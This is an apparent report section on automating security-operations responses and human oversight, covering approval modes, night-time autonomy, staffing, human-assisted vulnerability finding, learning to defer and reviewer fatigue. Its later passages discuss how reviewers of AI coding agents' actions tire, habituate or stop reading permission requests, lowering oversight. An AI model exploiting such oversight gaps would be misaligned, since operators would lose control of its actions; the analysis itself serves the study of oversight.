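Darktrace, which sells software that detects and blocks unusual network activity, described an early-morning attack on a customer in the Asia-Pacific region (Darktrace, 2022). The attack used XorDDoS, malware that takes over computers and uses them to flood other organisations' systems with traffic. The customer had set Darktrace's software to human confirmation mode, in which it proposes an action and waits for approval.

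Around midnight on 15 August, somebody logged in to one of the customer's internet-facing computers, probably after guessing the password. Darktrace's log then shows the following:

- 06:07: the computer downloaded a compressed file from an Iraqi website that was highly unusual for this network.
- 06:36: the software recommended blocking all the computer's outgoing connections for an hour.
- 06:59: malicious programs disguised as text files arrived.
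- 07:04: the computer was repeatedly trying to contact the attacker's servers.
- 08:54: the customer's staff quarantined it.

A person would have had to approve the block within 23 minutes to stop the malicious programs from arriving. Darktrace suspects that the customer's employees weren't online yet. Darktrace's own analysts were working and sent alerts, which sped up the response, but the quarantine still had to wait for the customer's staff. The customer's firewall apparently blocked the computer's attempts to reach the attacker, which seems to have limited the harm.

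Judging by the log, an automatic block would probably have stopped the download at 06:59 and gained some time. Darktrace's conclusion that it would have "entirely prevented" the attack is a vendor's conjecture about its own product, and it goes further than the log supports. The block would have started at 06:36 and ended at 07:36, 78 minutes before the staff acted. The attacker could already log in and might have tried again, or sent the files in directly, which a block on outgoing connections might not have stopped. However, the software might have imposed another block as soon as it saw more suspicious activity. Darktrace also chose which case to publish, and a case in which its software cut off a harmless server would not have helped sell the product.

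### Rules that change with the clock

A SOC can avoid this situation by requiring approval only when someone is there to give it. The software then requests approval by day, with people in the loop, and acts by itself at night, with people out of it. Darktrace lets customers limit automatic responses to certain times, devices or events, so the XorDDoS customer could have kept human confirmation for working hours and allowed automatic blocks before nine. Automating only at night requires less trust in the software than full automation, which Darktrace says many customers switch to within weeks of starting with human confirmation.

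Triage Warden's *Agentic AI Response* shows how to change a tool's autonomy by time of day. At the "assisted" level, the AI only makes suggestions and people carry out every action. At "supervised", it carries out low-risk actions and needs approval for the rest. At "autonomous", it carries out everything except the most dangerous actions and actions against protected systems. The sample configuration uses the supervised level from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and the autonomous level from 17:00 to 9:00 every day.

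These rules don't cover Saturday and Sunday between 9:00 and 17:00. During those hours the tool uses its default level, supervised, so it requests approval when there may be nobody to give it.

Exceptions for particular actions and for the severity of the incident also override the time rules. In the sample, isolating a computer stays at the assisted level at all hours, as does nearly every action in a critical incident.

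| Action | Tuesday 14:00 | Saturday 14:00 | Sunday 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Person does it | Person does it | Person does it |
| Medium-risk action in a critical incident | Person does it | Person does it | Person does it |
| Medium-risk action in a high-severity incident | Needs approval | Needs approval | Automatic |
| Medium-risk action in a low-severity incident | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

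On the night of the Mimikatz alert, the system under this configuration would suggest isolating the accounts department's laptop but would leave it connected. By default, Triage Warden gives a senior analyst two hours to answer an approval request. After that, it reminds the approvers and can pass the request to a manager, but it doesn't carry out the action.

Keeping people in charge of critical incidents is well justified, but here it cancels much of the night rule's effect. An organisation that adds such a rule because it fears ransomware should check how the rule affects the handling of a ransomware alert. This is easy in Triage Warden, which has a command that shows what the tool would decide for a given action and severity.

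Time rules are also a worse guide than a rota to who is on duty. The documented rules use hours and days of the week, so on a public holiday that falls on a Monday the tool would wait for people who are at home. Tying the level of autonomy to the rota, and to a test page that the analyst answers at the start of each shift, would deal with holidays and most absences. But anyone who can edit the rota could then change what the software may do, so the rota would need as much protection as the containment settings.

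### Mistakes last longer at night

Giving software more freedom at night has a serious drawback: if nobody is there to approve an action, nobody is there to reverse it either. Suppose the software wrongly isolates the payment server from the earlier cost example. On a Tuesday afternoon, an analyst might reconnect it within ten minutes. If the mistake happens at 23:00, the server may stay offline until 9:00. At $10,000 an hour in failed payments, the same mistake costs about $1,700 by day and $100,000 overnight, or 60 times as much. (The figures are invented, and the overnight one is too high if few customers pay at 3 a.m.)

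If isolation prevents a $500,000 loss day or night, the cost threshold is 0.3% by day and 17% overnight. An alert with a 9% chance of being real would justify automatic isolation on Tuesday afternoon but not at night, which is the opposite of what a night rule allows.

This comparison makes the night rule look worse than it is, because an unstopped attack also lasts longer at night. By day, an analyst would soon look at the alert anyway, so automatic isolation prevents only about ten minutes of damage. If the attacker does $50,000 of damage an hour for ten hours, the threshold is 17% both day and night, since the outage and the attack both last 60 times as long at night. If the attacker does all $500,000 of damage in the first hour, the threshold is about 2% by day and still 17% overnight. So the drawback matters most with fast attacks, where the damage soon stops growing but the cost of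 a wrongful outage keeps growing until morning.

The software can limit that harm by taking a narrower or shorter action. Suppose an on-call engineer has a 50% chance of taking over within an hour. Suppose also that an attack resumes if a temporary measure ends before anyone takes over.

| Response at 23:00 | Cost if the alert is false | Average loss prevented if it is real | Average result when p = 9% |
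|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server until morning | $100,000 | $500,000 | −$46,000 |
| Isolate the server for an hour | $10,000 | $250,000 | +$13,000 |
| Block its outgoing connections until morning | $5,000 | $300,000 | +$22,000 |
| Block its outgoing connections for an hour | $500 | $150,000 | +$13,000 |

A time limit makes isolation worthwhile only because the engineer might take over. If the chance of that were below about 20%, even an hour's isolation would do more harm than good on average.

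The narrow block is worthwhile even if it lasts all night, because the server can still do most of its work. The average result would be better if the block expired after an hour unless the software detected new signs of an attack. It would rise to about $27,000 if real attacks always showed such signs and harmless activity never did. No detector is that accurate, and a patient attacker could stay quiet for an hour. But a blocked computer can still show signs of an attack. Darktrace's software detected the XorDDoS computer trying to reach the attacker after staff had quarantined it.

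Darktrace offers several narrow responses of this kind. Its software can block only connections that resemble the suspicious one, such as outgoing file transfers, or restrict a computer to what it normally does. A payment server restricted in the second way could probably keep taking payments. That restriction would work badly during an emergency repair, when engineers have good reasons to do unusual things.

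Because mistakes last longer, a SOC should also measure their duration as well as their number. The automatic system in Canale's simulation took two wrongful actions a day. If each lasted ten minutes, they would cause 20 minutes of disruption, but if each lasted ten hours, they would cause 20 hours of it, and the number of wrongful actions would be the same.

Attackers can exploit the difference in autonomy by provoking a false isolation at midnight instead of noon. Triage Warden limits how many actions the AI may take per hour and how many targets one action may affect, whatever the level of autonomy. Setting these limits lower at night would make sense, even if the software needs less approval then.

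### Paying for someone to be awake

Having more staff at night would help with both errors, because an analyst on duty can stop a real attack and reverse a wrongful isolation. It would also make asking first far more useful, as in the earlier timeout example.

Keeping someone on duty at all times is expensive. Filling one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by a security training institute, found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, yet the most common size for a fully staffed SOC was two to ten people. Even a team of ten could keep only two people on duty at all times, with nobody left for other work. Many of the 79% therefore probably depend on a single analyst at night, on-call staff at home or an outside company.

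Staffing is even thinner at weekends and on holidays. In Semperis's survey, 78% of organisations cut their SOC staff by at least half at those times, and 6% had nobody on duty. According to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, the survey covered 1,500 professionals, and the main reason for the cuts was employees' work-life balance.

The cheapest way to improve on this is to have an analyst on call overnight, who can sleep until an alert comes in. In the 2025 survey, Crowley found that 73% of organisations let SOC staff work remotely at least some of the time, so the analyst may not need to travel. They still have to wake up, sign in and understand the alert, which could easily take 15 minutes. On-call cover therefore works best when the software can apply a narrow block in the meantime.

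A large company can instead run a "follow-the-sun" SOC, in which teams in different time zones hand over to each other so that everyone works by day. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) lists this as the third most common arrangement among 444 respondents, well behind the single central SOC, which a third of them have. The analysts on duty are always awake, but one in Singapore may not know, for example, that the Dublin office is running payroll that night.

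Hiring is also slow. Lack of skilled staff was the most common operational challenge in the 2026 survey, and Crowley reports that SOCs get technology budgets faster than approval to hire. Some SOCs will therefore automate their night shifts whether or not the software is ready.

Outside monitoring services spread the cost of a night shift over many customers. In the 2025 survey, 38% of the SOCs that described how they handle monitoring outsourced at least part of it. According to the 2026 survey, SOCs often outsource monitoring to cover nights and weekends, or to have someone else check alerts first. Sophos (2026), which sells such a service, recommends round-the-clock monitoring by one or an equivalent. In its data, the median time to detect an attack was two days for customers it already monitored and five days in its other cases. This difference probably overstates the benefit of monitoring,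 because organisations that call in emergency help are often those whose own detection has failed.

Outside analysts also need permission to act. In the XorDDoS case, Darktrace's analysts had noticed the attack, but the computer stayed connected until the customer's staff quarantined it. A contract for night cover should list the systems that outside analysts may isolate without calling anyone, and should also allow them to reconnect those systems.

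## Systems that run alone and use human help when it is offered

Some security software can finish its work alone but does it better with human help. Unlike software that needs an analyst's approval, it doesn't have to wait for an answer or a timeout. The best-documented examples look for flaws in programs rather than for intruders, and they grew out of a contest that banned human help.

### A contest without people

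DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC*, seven systems competed for nearly twelve hours on a network with no outside connection. They had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, repair their own copies and look for weaknesses in their opponents' copies. They also earned points for keeping the programs working, so a system couldn't win by switching everything off. Computerworld reported that the systems' builders watched from a cordoned-off area.

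The winner, Mayhem, was invited to play against human teams in a hacking contest that started the next day. The programme manager, Mike Walker, said that anything better than last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, takes the Grand Challenge as proof that automated defence is feasible, but describes full autonomy as a partnership in which people supply the strategy and software supplies speed and scale.

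### How HaCRS asks for help

The seven systems had managed to exploit only 20 of the more than 80 flawed programs in the contest. Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017), in *Rise of the HaCRS*, added human help to Mechanical Phish, the system that came third. (HaCRS stands for human-assisted cyber reasoning system.)

Mechanical Phish relies on fuzzing, running a program on many slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. The first input is the word "fuzz". The fuzzer eventually gets stuck because random changes rarely produce an input that passes a strict check. A second technique, symbolic execution, then calculates an input that would pass. The inputs it finds usually change the program's behavior only slightly. In a game, for example, it might find a different move but not a way to win.

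When the automated analysis stalls, HaCRS gives a person the small task of making the program do something that no earlier input has made it do. The person sees a short description of the program, records of earlier sessions and a list of messages that the program can print but hasn't printed yet. They type into a terminal, and a score shows how much new code they have reached. The task requires no knowledge of security. The helpers were just over 300 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and five computer science students.

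HaCRS gives each new input to the fuzzer, which alters it in the usual way. People typed valid equations into one of the programs, a calculator, without crashing it. The fuzzer then found the flaw by adding a symbol to one of those equations. The fuzzer found nothing in an hour when it started from automatically generated inputs. HaCRS also shows the fuzzer's discoveries to later helpers as examples, after another tool has made them as readable as possible.

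If a helper runs out of time or presses the abort button, that task ends and the automated analysis continues. If nobody helps, HaCRS still works but finds fewer flaws.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested several combinations on 85 of the contest's programs:

| Method | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, including the students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzing | 28 | 43% |
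| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| All three | 56 | 53% |

People added 20 crashes whether or not symbolic execution was running, so human help and symbolic execution hardly overlapped. People working alone found almost nothing. The researchers paid the Mechanical Turk workers about $2,000 in total, or $100 for each extra crash.

The 85 programs suited human helpers because the researchers had left out those that didn't use readable text. Six of the 85 still required technical knowledge and did nothing with an everyday meaning, and human help added nothing to fuzzing on those six. The experiment also compared plenty of help with none. HaCRS kept sending out tasks until people stopped making progress, and it reused saved answers when a request came up again, so it is unclear how well the system would do if people answered only half the requests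 or only during the day.

### Language models take over the helpers' job

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with a final of about 143 hours. According to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, seven systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws, and the rules again banned human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and spent about $152 per task.

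In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the systems' code and records and counted 25 real flaws rather than 18. Four of the seven systems had a language model write new inputs when the fuzzer got stuck, a job HaCRS gave to people. The systems found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, often because the input needed a complicated format or had to satisfy a logical condition. Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit.

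People could still have helped in other ways, such as by restarting failed systems. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and the last-place system crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. Their builders weren't allowed to restart them. The winner scored 393 points to the runner-up's 219 and gained most of that lead after its closest rivals had stopped, so an engineer checking on the systems once a day might have changed the result.

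People were also better at noticing bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler repair agents, both using a language model from early 2025. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing the flaw, and one made an image library draw edges in the wrong colours. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But spotting one can require detailed knowledge of the software, so this kind of help is harder to buy on Mechanical Turk than help with a pizza order or an equation.

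### A person as a source of information

HaCRS asks for help when it is stuck, but software can also calculate whether a question is worth asking. Booker and Musman's planner, which keeps a probability for each possible state of the network, uses a type of model that can do this. In such a model, some actions are useful only for the information they provide. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the standard example, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. Finding the treasure gains 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time.

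Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. After listening once, opening the likelier door is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

which is still a loss. If a second attempt at listening agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to 97%, and opening the door is worth about 6.7 points.

Asking a person is like listening, except that the person may not answer. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, modelled this for robots that lose track of where they are in an office building and can ask the people who work there. They call these people human observation providers, because they tell the robot where it is but not what to do. Each person has an availability α (the probability of answering), an accuracy η (the probability that an answer is right) and a cost of interruption λ. A question then has three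 possible results:

- a right answer, with probability αη
- a wrong answer, with probability α(1 − η)
- no answer, with probability 1 − α.

If it gets no answer, the robot takes the best action it can without one. Repeating the question doesn't help, whereas a second reading from a noisy sensor might.

The model subtracts a penalty λ for an interruption only if the person answers, which happens with probability α. If an answer improves the robot's decision by V on average, asking is therefore worth about α(V − λ). Low availability makes this value smaller but doesn't change its sign, so the robot should ask whenever V is greater than λ, even if an answer is unlikely. This is no longer true if the robot has to stand still while it waits.

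The payment server from the earlier cost example shows how much α and η matter. An alert has a 9% chance of being real, wrongful isolation costs $100,000, and isolation during a real attack prevents a loss of $500,000. Without help, the software leaves the server connected. Suppose it isolates the server if an analyst says that the attack is real. If the interruption costs nothing and any answer comes in time, asking is worth

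α × [0.09η × $500,000 − 0.91(1 − η) × $100,000]

or nothing, if that is negative.

| Analyst's accuracy | Answers 90% of the time | Answers 60% of the time | Answers 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,500 | $27,000 | $9,000 |
| 90% | $28,300 | $18,800 | $6,300 |
| 80% | $16,000 | $10,700 | $3,600 |
| 70% | $3,800 | $2,500 | $800 |
| 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Halving the analyst's availability halves the value of asking, but a modest drop in the analyst's accuracy can remove nearly all of that value. When accuracy falls to about 67%, the analyst's answer is no longer enough to justify isolating the server.

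A designer seldom knows α and η in advance, so Rosenthal and colleagues had the robot estimate them as it worked. In a simulation with two helpers who answered 70% and 40% of the time, its estimates reached 67% and 41% over 5,000 runs. Both estimates started at zero and rose because the robot sometimes tried actions at random. A version that always chose the action it rated best learned very slowly, since asking never looked worthwhile. Security software set to treat the office as empty at night could similarly keep doing so after the company hires a night analyst.

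Rosenthal and colleagues also planned a robot's route through part of their building, using a study of when people were in their offices. The planner chose a longer route than necessary because it passed more people who were likely to be in. The researchers concluded that the robot would complete more of its trips this way, but gave no completion figures.

### Varying availability and accuracy

*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) used a similar model for a simulated drone hunting a moving target across a square kilometre of countryside. A person watches the area through cameras and marks landmarks on a map. The drone can ask, for instance, whether the target is north of the farm, and the person can also volunteer information. The drone earns 100 points for catching the target and loses 1 for each question. It keeps flying while it asks, so an unanswered question doesn't delay it. Its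 planner assumes that the person's availability and accuracy are fixed and known in advance.

Burks and colleagues first simulated the human helper too. When the helper was available 90% of the time and 90% accurate, the drone caught the target in 82% of 250 trials, compared with 63% without help. They then varied the helper's availability and accuracy between 30% and 95%, along with the values the planner assumed for each.

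A person with 50% accuracy did not significantly improve the drone's performance, since their answers were effectively random. A person with 30% accuracy could still be useful, because the planner could treat a "yes" as evidence for "no". Underestimating the person's accuracy was slightly better than overestimating it. Higher availability generally helped, but the planner's assumption about it made little difference. When that assumption was correct, even availability had no strong effect. However, there were only 50 trials for each combination, so chance could easily explain a difference of 15 percentage points between two of them. Help did not make the drone perform significantly worse than it did alone in any of the tests.

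Next, 36 real people each helped the drone in three ways, with 15 minutes for each search:

| Kind of help | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None (40 trials) | 47.5% |
| Person only answers questions | 77.8% |
| Person only volunteers information | 88.9% |
| Both | 97.2% |

On average, people answered only 57% of the drone's questions, partly because some found the questions hard to notice. The share of questions a person answered had no clear effect on how quickly they caught the target. One person answered 31% and caught it in 188 seconds, while another answered 80% and took 168 seconds. More accurate people tended to be faster, but accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation in capture time.

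This is weaker evidence than it may seem that human availability is not a concern. Everyone in the study was at the screen the whole time, and the drone asked so many questions that missing one did little harm. A SOC, however, may need the answer to one particular question about an alert.

### What changes in a SOC

HARPS assumes that each question has an independent chance of being answered. At 57% availability, the probability that five questions in a row go unanswered is about 1.5%. But suppose a SOC has someone at a desk who always answers for 57% of the week, and nobody for the rest. Average availability is the same, but if an alert comes at a random time, there is a 43% chance that all five questions go unanswered. The software therefore needs information about whether anyone is there now, which the weekly average doesn't provide.

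The drone's target also moves at random, without reacting to the drone or to the person helping it. An attacker can strike when nobody is likely to answer, or set off so many alerts that analysts miss the important question. An attacker who has stolen an analyst's password can also answer the question. It is easy to plan for a person who is wrong at a constant rate of 70%, but much harder to plan for an account whose answers are honest for months before one is false.

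Bad answers do little harm to HaCRS because it can test them. It runs each input, and one that reaches no new code wastes only the worker's fee. A SOC's software can't test an analyst's opinion this way, but it can sometimes prompt the analyst for a fact that it can check. If an analyst says that hired testers ran Mimikatz on the accounts department's laptop, the software can look for a booking that covers that laptop and that night.

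Working without human help is also riskier in a SOC. Without help, HaCRS finds fewer flaws and the drone keeps searching, but security software must either isolate the payment server or leave it connected, and either choice could be an expensive mistake. Optional help therefore can't replace required approval for actions that an organisation never wants software to take alone. Optional help suits the laptop better, because the software can isolate it at once and reconnect it if an analyst confirms that testers were at work and the booking matches.

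Analysts can help even if they are off duty when an alert comes in. People in the HARPS study did at least as well by volunteering information as by answering questions. An analyst going home on Friday could, for example, record that testers will be working over the weekend. The record needs strong protection, because Canale's simulated attacker used false notes of this kind to make real attacks look harmless.

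## How many decisions people can review

A qualified analyst on duty can still miss an approval request because other alerts came first. Availability therefore depends on workload as well as the rota.

### One analyst and a queue

The simplest queue model is called M/M/1, and *The M/M/1 system* explains it using a single machine in a factory. Suppose that the machine is an analyst who takes five minutes per alert on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. The model assumes that:

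- alerts arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate
- handling times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution)
- the analyst takes alerts in order of arrival and never stops for a break.

If λ alerts arrive per hour and the analyst can handle μ, the average time from an alert's arrival to the analyst's decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For an analyst who can handle 12 alerts an hour, that is 20 minutes when 9 arrive per hour and an hour when 11 do. The two extra alerts triple the time because they cut the analyst's spare capacity from three alerts an hour to one.

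| Alerts per hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average time to a decision | Decided within 5 minutes | Decided within 22 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 39% | 89% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 22% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 8% | 31% |

A queue forms even though the analyst can keep up on average, because the analyst can't use quiet periods to review alerts that haven't arrived yet. As long as more than 12 alerts an hour arrive, the queue keeps growing.

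The earlier timeout example assumed that an analyst on duty takes five minutes on average to answer. In this model, that is true only when no other alert is waiting, so the best timeout also depends on how often alerts arrive. With that example's other numbers, one more minute of waiting loses 2 points. It gains 5 points when 9 alerts arrive per hour, but only 1.7 when 11 do. The software should wait if fewer than 10.8 alerts arrive per hour and act at once if more do, even with the same analyst on duty.

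Software that can count the alerts ahead of its request can use that count instead of these averages. If there are five, the analyst will take half an hour on average to decide on the request. The chance of an answer within five minutes is less than one in a thousand, so a five-minute timeout would just give the attacker five more minutes.

Handling approval requests before other alerts greatly reduces their delay if there are few of them. Suppose that one of the 11 alerts each hour is an approval request, and the analyst stops other work to handle it. The average time for that request falls from an hour to about five and a half minutes, while the average for the other alerts rises from 60 minutes to 65. The benefit disappears if the SOC marks most alerts as urgent. A second analyst sharing the queue would cut the average for all alerts to about six minutes, but would add a salary to every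 shift.

### Surges and alert fatigue

The assumption of steady, independent arrivals is the least realistic one, because a single attack can set off many alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre. In November 2021 an attacker took over a server there and used it to probe other computers, which set off about 1,100 alerts. More than 1,000 of them concerned the same series of login attempts, so an analyst could have dealt with those together. But if 30 unrelated alerts arrive at once, an analyst who handles 12 an hour needs two and a half hours to clear them, however quiet the rest of the day is. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that such surges cause the most serious failures and proposes forecasting them so that a SOC can call in more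 analysts beforehand.

The supercomputing centre's SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. If each member handled 12 alerts an hour for eight hours, together they could review 864. No approval policy would let them review every alert, so software has to group, close or act on most of them. Since 2020 the centre has had a router that handles some alerts without human involvement, for example by blocking the addresses concerned. Nearly half the alerts were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the detection rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Better detection of the same events would not remove these alerts, though a rule that takes account of the explanation might.

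Alert fatigue is the usual name for the effect of this load on analysts. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three measures: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label as malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift. Fatigue is present when any of these exceeds a limit set by the SOC. This definition usefully separates a shortage of time from a decline in judgement, which can have different remedies. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for the most severe ones and relying on the tool's severity score. These habits shorten the queue but can hide real attacks, and an adversary can exploit an overloaded team.

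### Learning to defer

If people can review only some alerts, the software has to choose which ones. Rejection learning, an approach dating back to 1970, sends a person the cases the model is least confident about. Its weakness is that it ignores whether the person would do any better than the model.

Learning to defer, which David Madras and two colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the probability that the model is right about a case and the probability that the person would be right, and hands the case over only if the second is higher. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about one alert and an analyst is 60% likely, while for a second alert the model is 90% likely to be right and the analyst 98%. Rejection learning would send the analyst the first alert, even though the analyst would probably do worse than the model, while learning to defer would send the second.

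The system learns this from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. In many versions, researchers train the model and the rule for handing over together, and count only the errors of whoever makes the decision. Training then doesn't reward the model for being accurate on cases that a person will handle. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a system is highly vulnerable to changes in who is available. When the analysts go home, the software has to decide the alerts it never learned to judge. Alves and colleagues therefore train the model separately, on every case. A SOC that expects its software to act alone at night should ask for the same, even if joint training gives slightly better results while people are there.

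There is little evidence on learning to defer in security. Ndichu and colleagues describe one system that sent analysts 37% fewer security alerts, but the analysts' feedback was simulated. Of the 87 main studies of alert screening they reviewed, only a few had evidence from working security operations centers.

### Limits on each person's workload

If one analyst were more accurate than the software and every colleague on every kind of alert, learning to defer would send that analyst everything. Alves and colleagues, who work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints) to avoid this. It works in three steps:

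1. A model estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates, for each analyst, the probability of judging that case correctly.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, choosing the combination with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps everyone within their limit.

Only the third step uses the limits, so changing them doesn't require retraining either model. If an analyst is ill, a manager sets that person's limit to zero and the solver divides the work among the others. The second model needs only one analyst's verdict per past case, which is what a SOC's records usually contain.

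Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, although in one of the six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random. When the model decided every case itself, errors cost between 22% and 45% more than with DeCCaF. This is a rough estimate of the cost of having no analysts available in this simulation, and it depends on how accurate the researchers made the analysts. They also varied each analyst's limit by only about a fifth and never took anyone off the team, so they did not test how DeCCaF handles a large drop in review capacity, which matters most to a SOC at night.

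The system may also send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and show whether an analyst's accuracy has changed.

A daily limit doesn't prevent a queue. DeCCaF could give an analyst 96 alerts in a day, a full eight hours' work, without accounting for 30 of them arriving in the same minute. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes the queue in its model of a social media platform. Software decides which posts to send for human review and in what order, and every post it sends makes the others wait longer. The harm from asking a person therefore depends on what else is waiting, whereas the earlier payment-server example treated it as a fixed number. Asking about a doubtful laptop does little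 harm on a quiet afternoon but a lot when it delays a request about the login server.

### Reviewers who get tired

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that uses a curve to estimate a person's current accuracy from the number of cases they have already judged. DeCCaF, by contrast, assumes that an analyst's accuracy stays the same all day. On one of FALCON's curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up and then falls towards 70%. Each case the software hands over moves the person along the curve, so getting their judgment on a difficult case now may make a later answer less accurate. FALCON learns a policy for this trade-off by trial and error on many simulated sessions, keeping the share of cases that go to the person within a set range.

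The researchers tested FALCON with simulated experts on four collections of images, including slides of colon tissue. Averaged over different divisions of work between person and software, its accuracy was one to three percentage points higher than the best competing method's. On one collection, the advantage was about five points when the experts tired quickly and less than one when they hardly tired, as one would expect if tracking fatigue causes the improvement.

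To check FALCON against human data, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a 1997 study of radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON still did best with this curve, but the experts were simulated. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the next session. An analyst who has closed 50 duplicate alerts and had lunch is probably less tired than one who has spent three hours on a single intrusion, but FALCON would treat the first as more tired because it counts cases.

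### Sending fewer actions for review

If people become less accurate as they review more actions, asking them to review everything can be less safe than asking them to review most things. Turan (2026) calculated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing new software. Turan chose mostly difficult examples and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. A language model scored each action's risk. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

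Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
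| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer with a capacity of 50 reviews all 125 actions, their reliability falls to its minimum of 20% by about the ninetieth. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread, this decline alone would let about 36% of them pass, close to the 39% that Turan reports. Sending only 72% of actions for review means the reviewer stops after 90, at about the point where reliability reaches its minimum. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but fewer pass in total.

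The result depends heavily on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If the simulated reviewer had had a capacity of 125, it would have caught everything, and full review would have been best. The assumed decline is also very steep, at 80 percentage points in 40 reviews, compared with 12 in 100 for the radiologists. At the radiologists' rate, each extra review would have reduced accuracy on later ones very little, so reviewing all 125 actions would probably have been the safest policy. The safest share of 64% to 72% is therefore not a target for a SOC. It also comes from a set in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas most security alerts are harmless.

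Even the labels are debatable. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three different reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

Studies of real reviewers suggest that scrutiny declines, but they don't show how fast. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue or habit could explain this, but so could better code or reviewers having learned which changes were harmless. The reviewers also took longer as they gained experience, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that they were approving changes faster and faster. About half became more approving, and 28% became less so.

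In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they had stopped reviewing the information in an AI assistant's permission requests because they were rushed, tired or given too much to read. This matters to a SOC that plans to automate whatever its analysts always approve, because a hundred approvals in a row may mean either that the action is safe or that the analysts have stopped reviewing the requests.

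### Reviewing every alert or acting on every alert

A model by Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, has no fatigue in it, yet full review still lowers the share of attacks that the SOC acts on. Three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst reviews a randomly chosen share r of the alerts, confirming 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless events. The software acts on every alert that the analyst doesn't review. The shares of attacks and harmless events that lead to action are then

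detection = 0.984 × [0.90r + (1 − r)]

false alarms = 0.143 × [0.05r + (1 − r)]

Raising the review rate r from 12% to 100% cuts false alarms from 0.126 to 0.007, but also cuts detection from 0.971 to 0.885. Detection falls because the analyst mistakenly dismisses one in ten of the real attacks they review, and under full review they review every attack.

So the drop in detection comes from the default action. Many of the products described earlier do nothing if no one answers, and with that default the same formulas give the opposite result:

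| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection if software acts on the rest | False alarms if software acts on the rest | Detection if software ignores the rest | False alarms if software ignores the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 0.221 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.885 | 0.007 |

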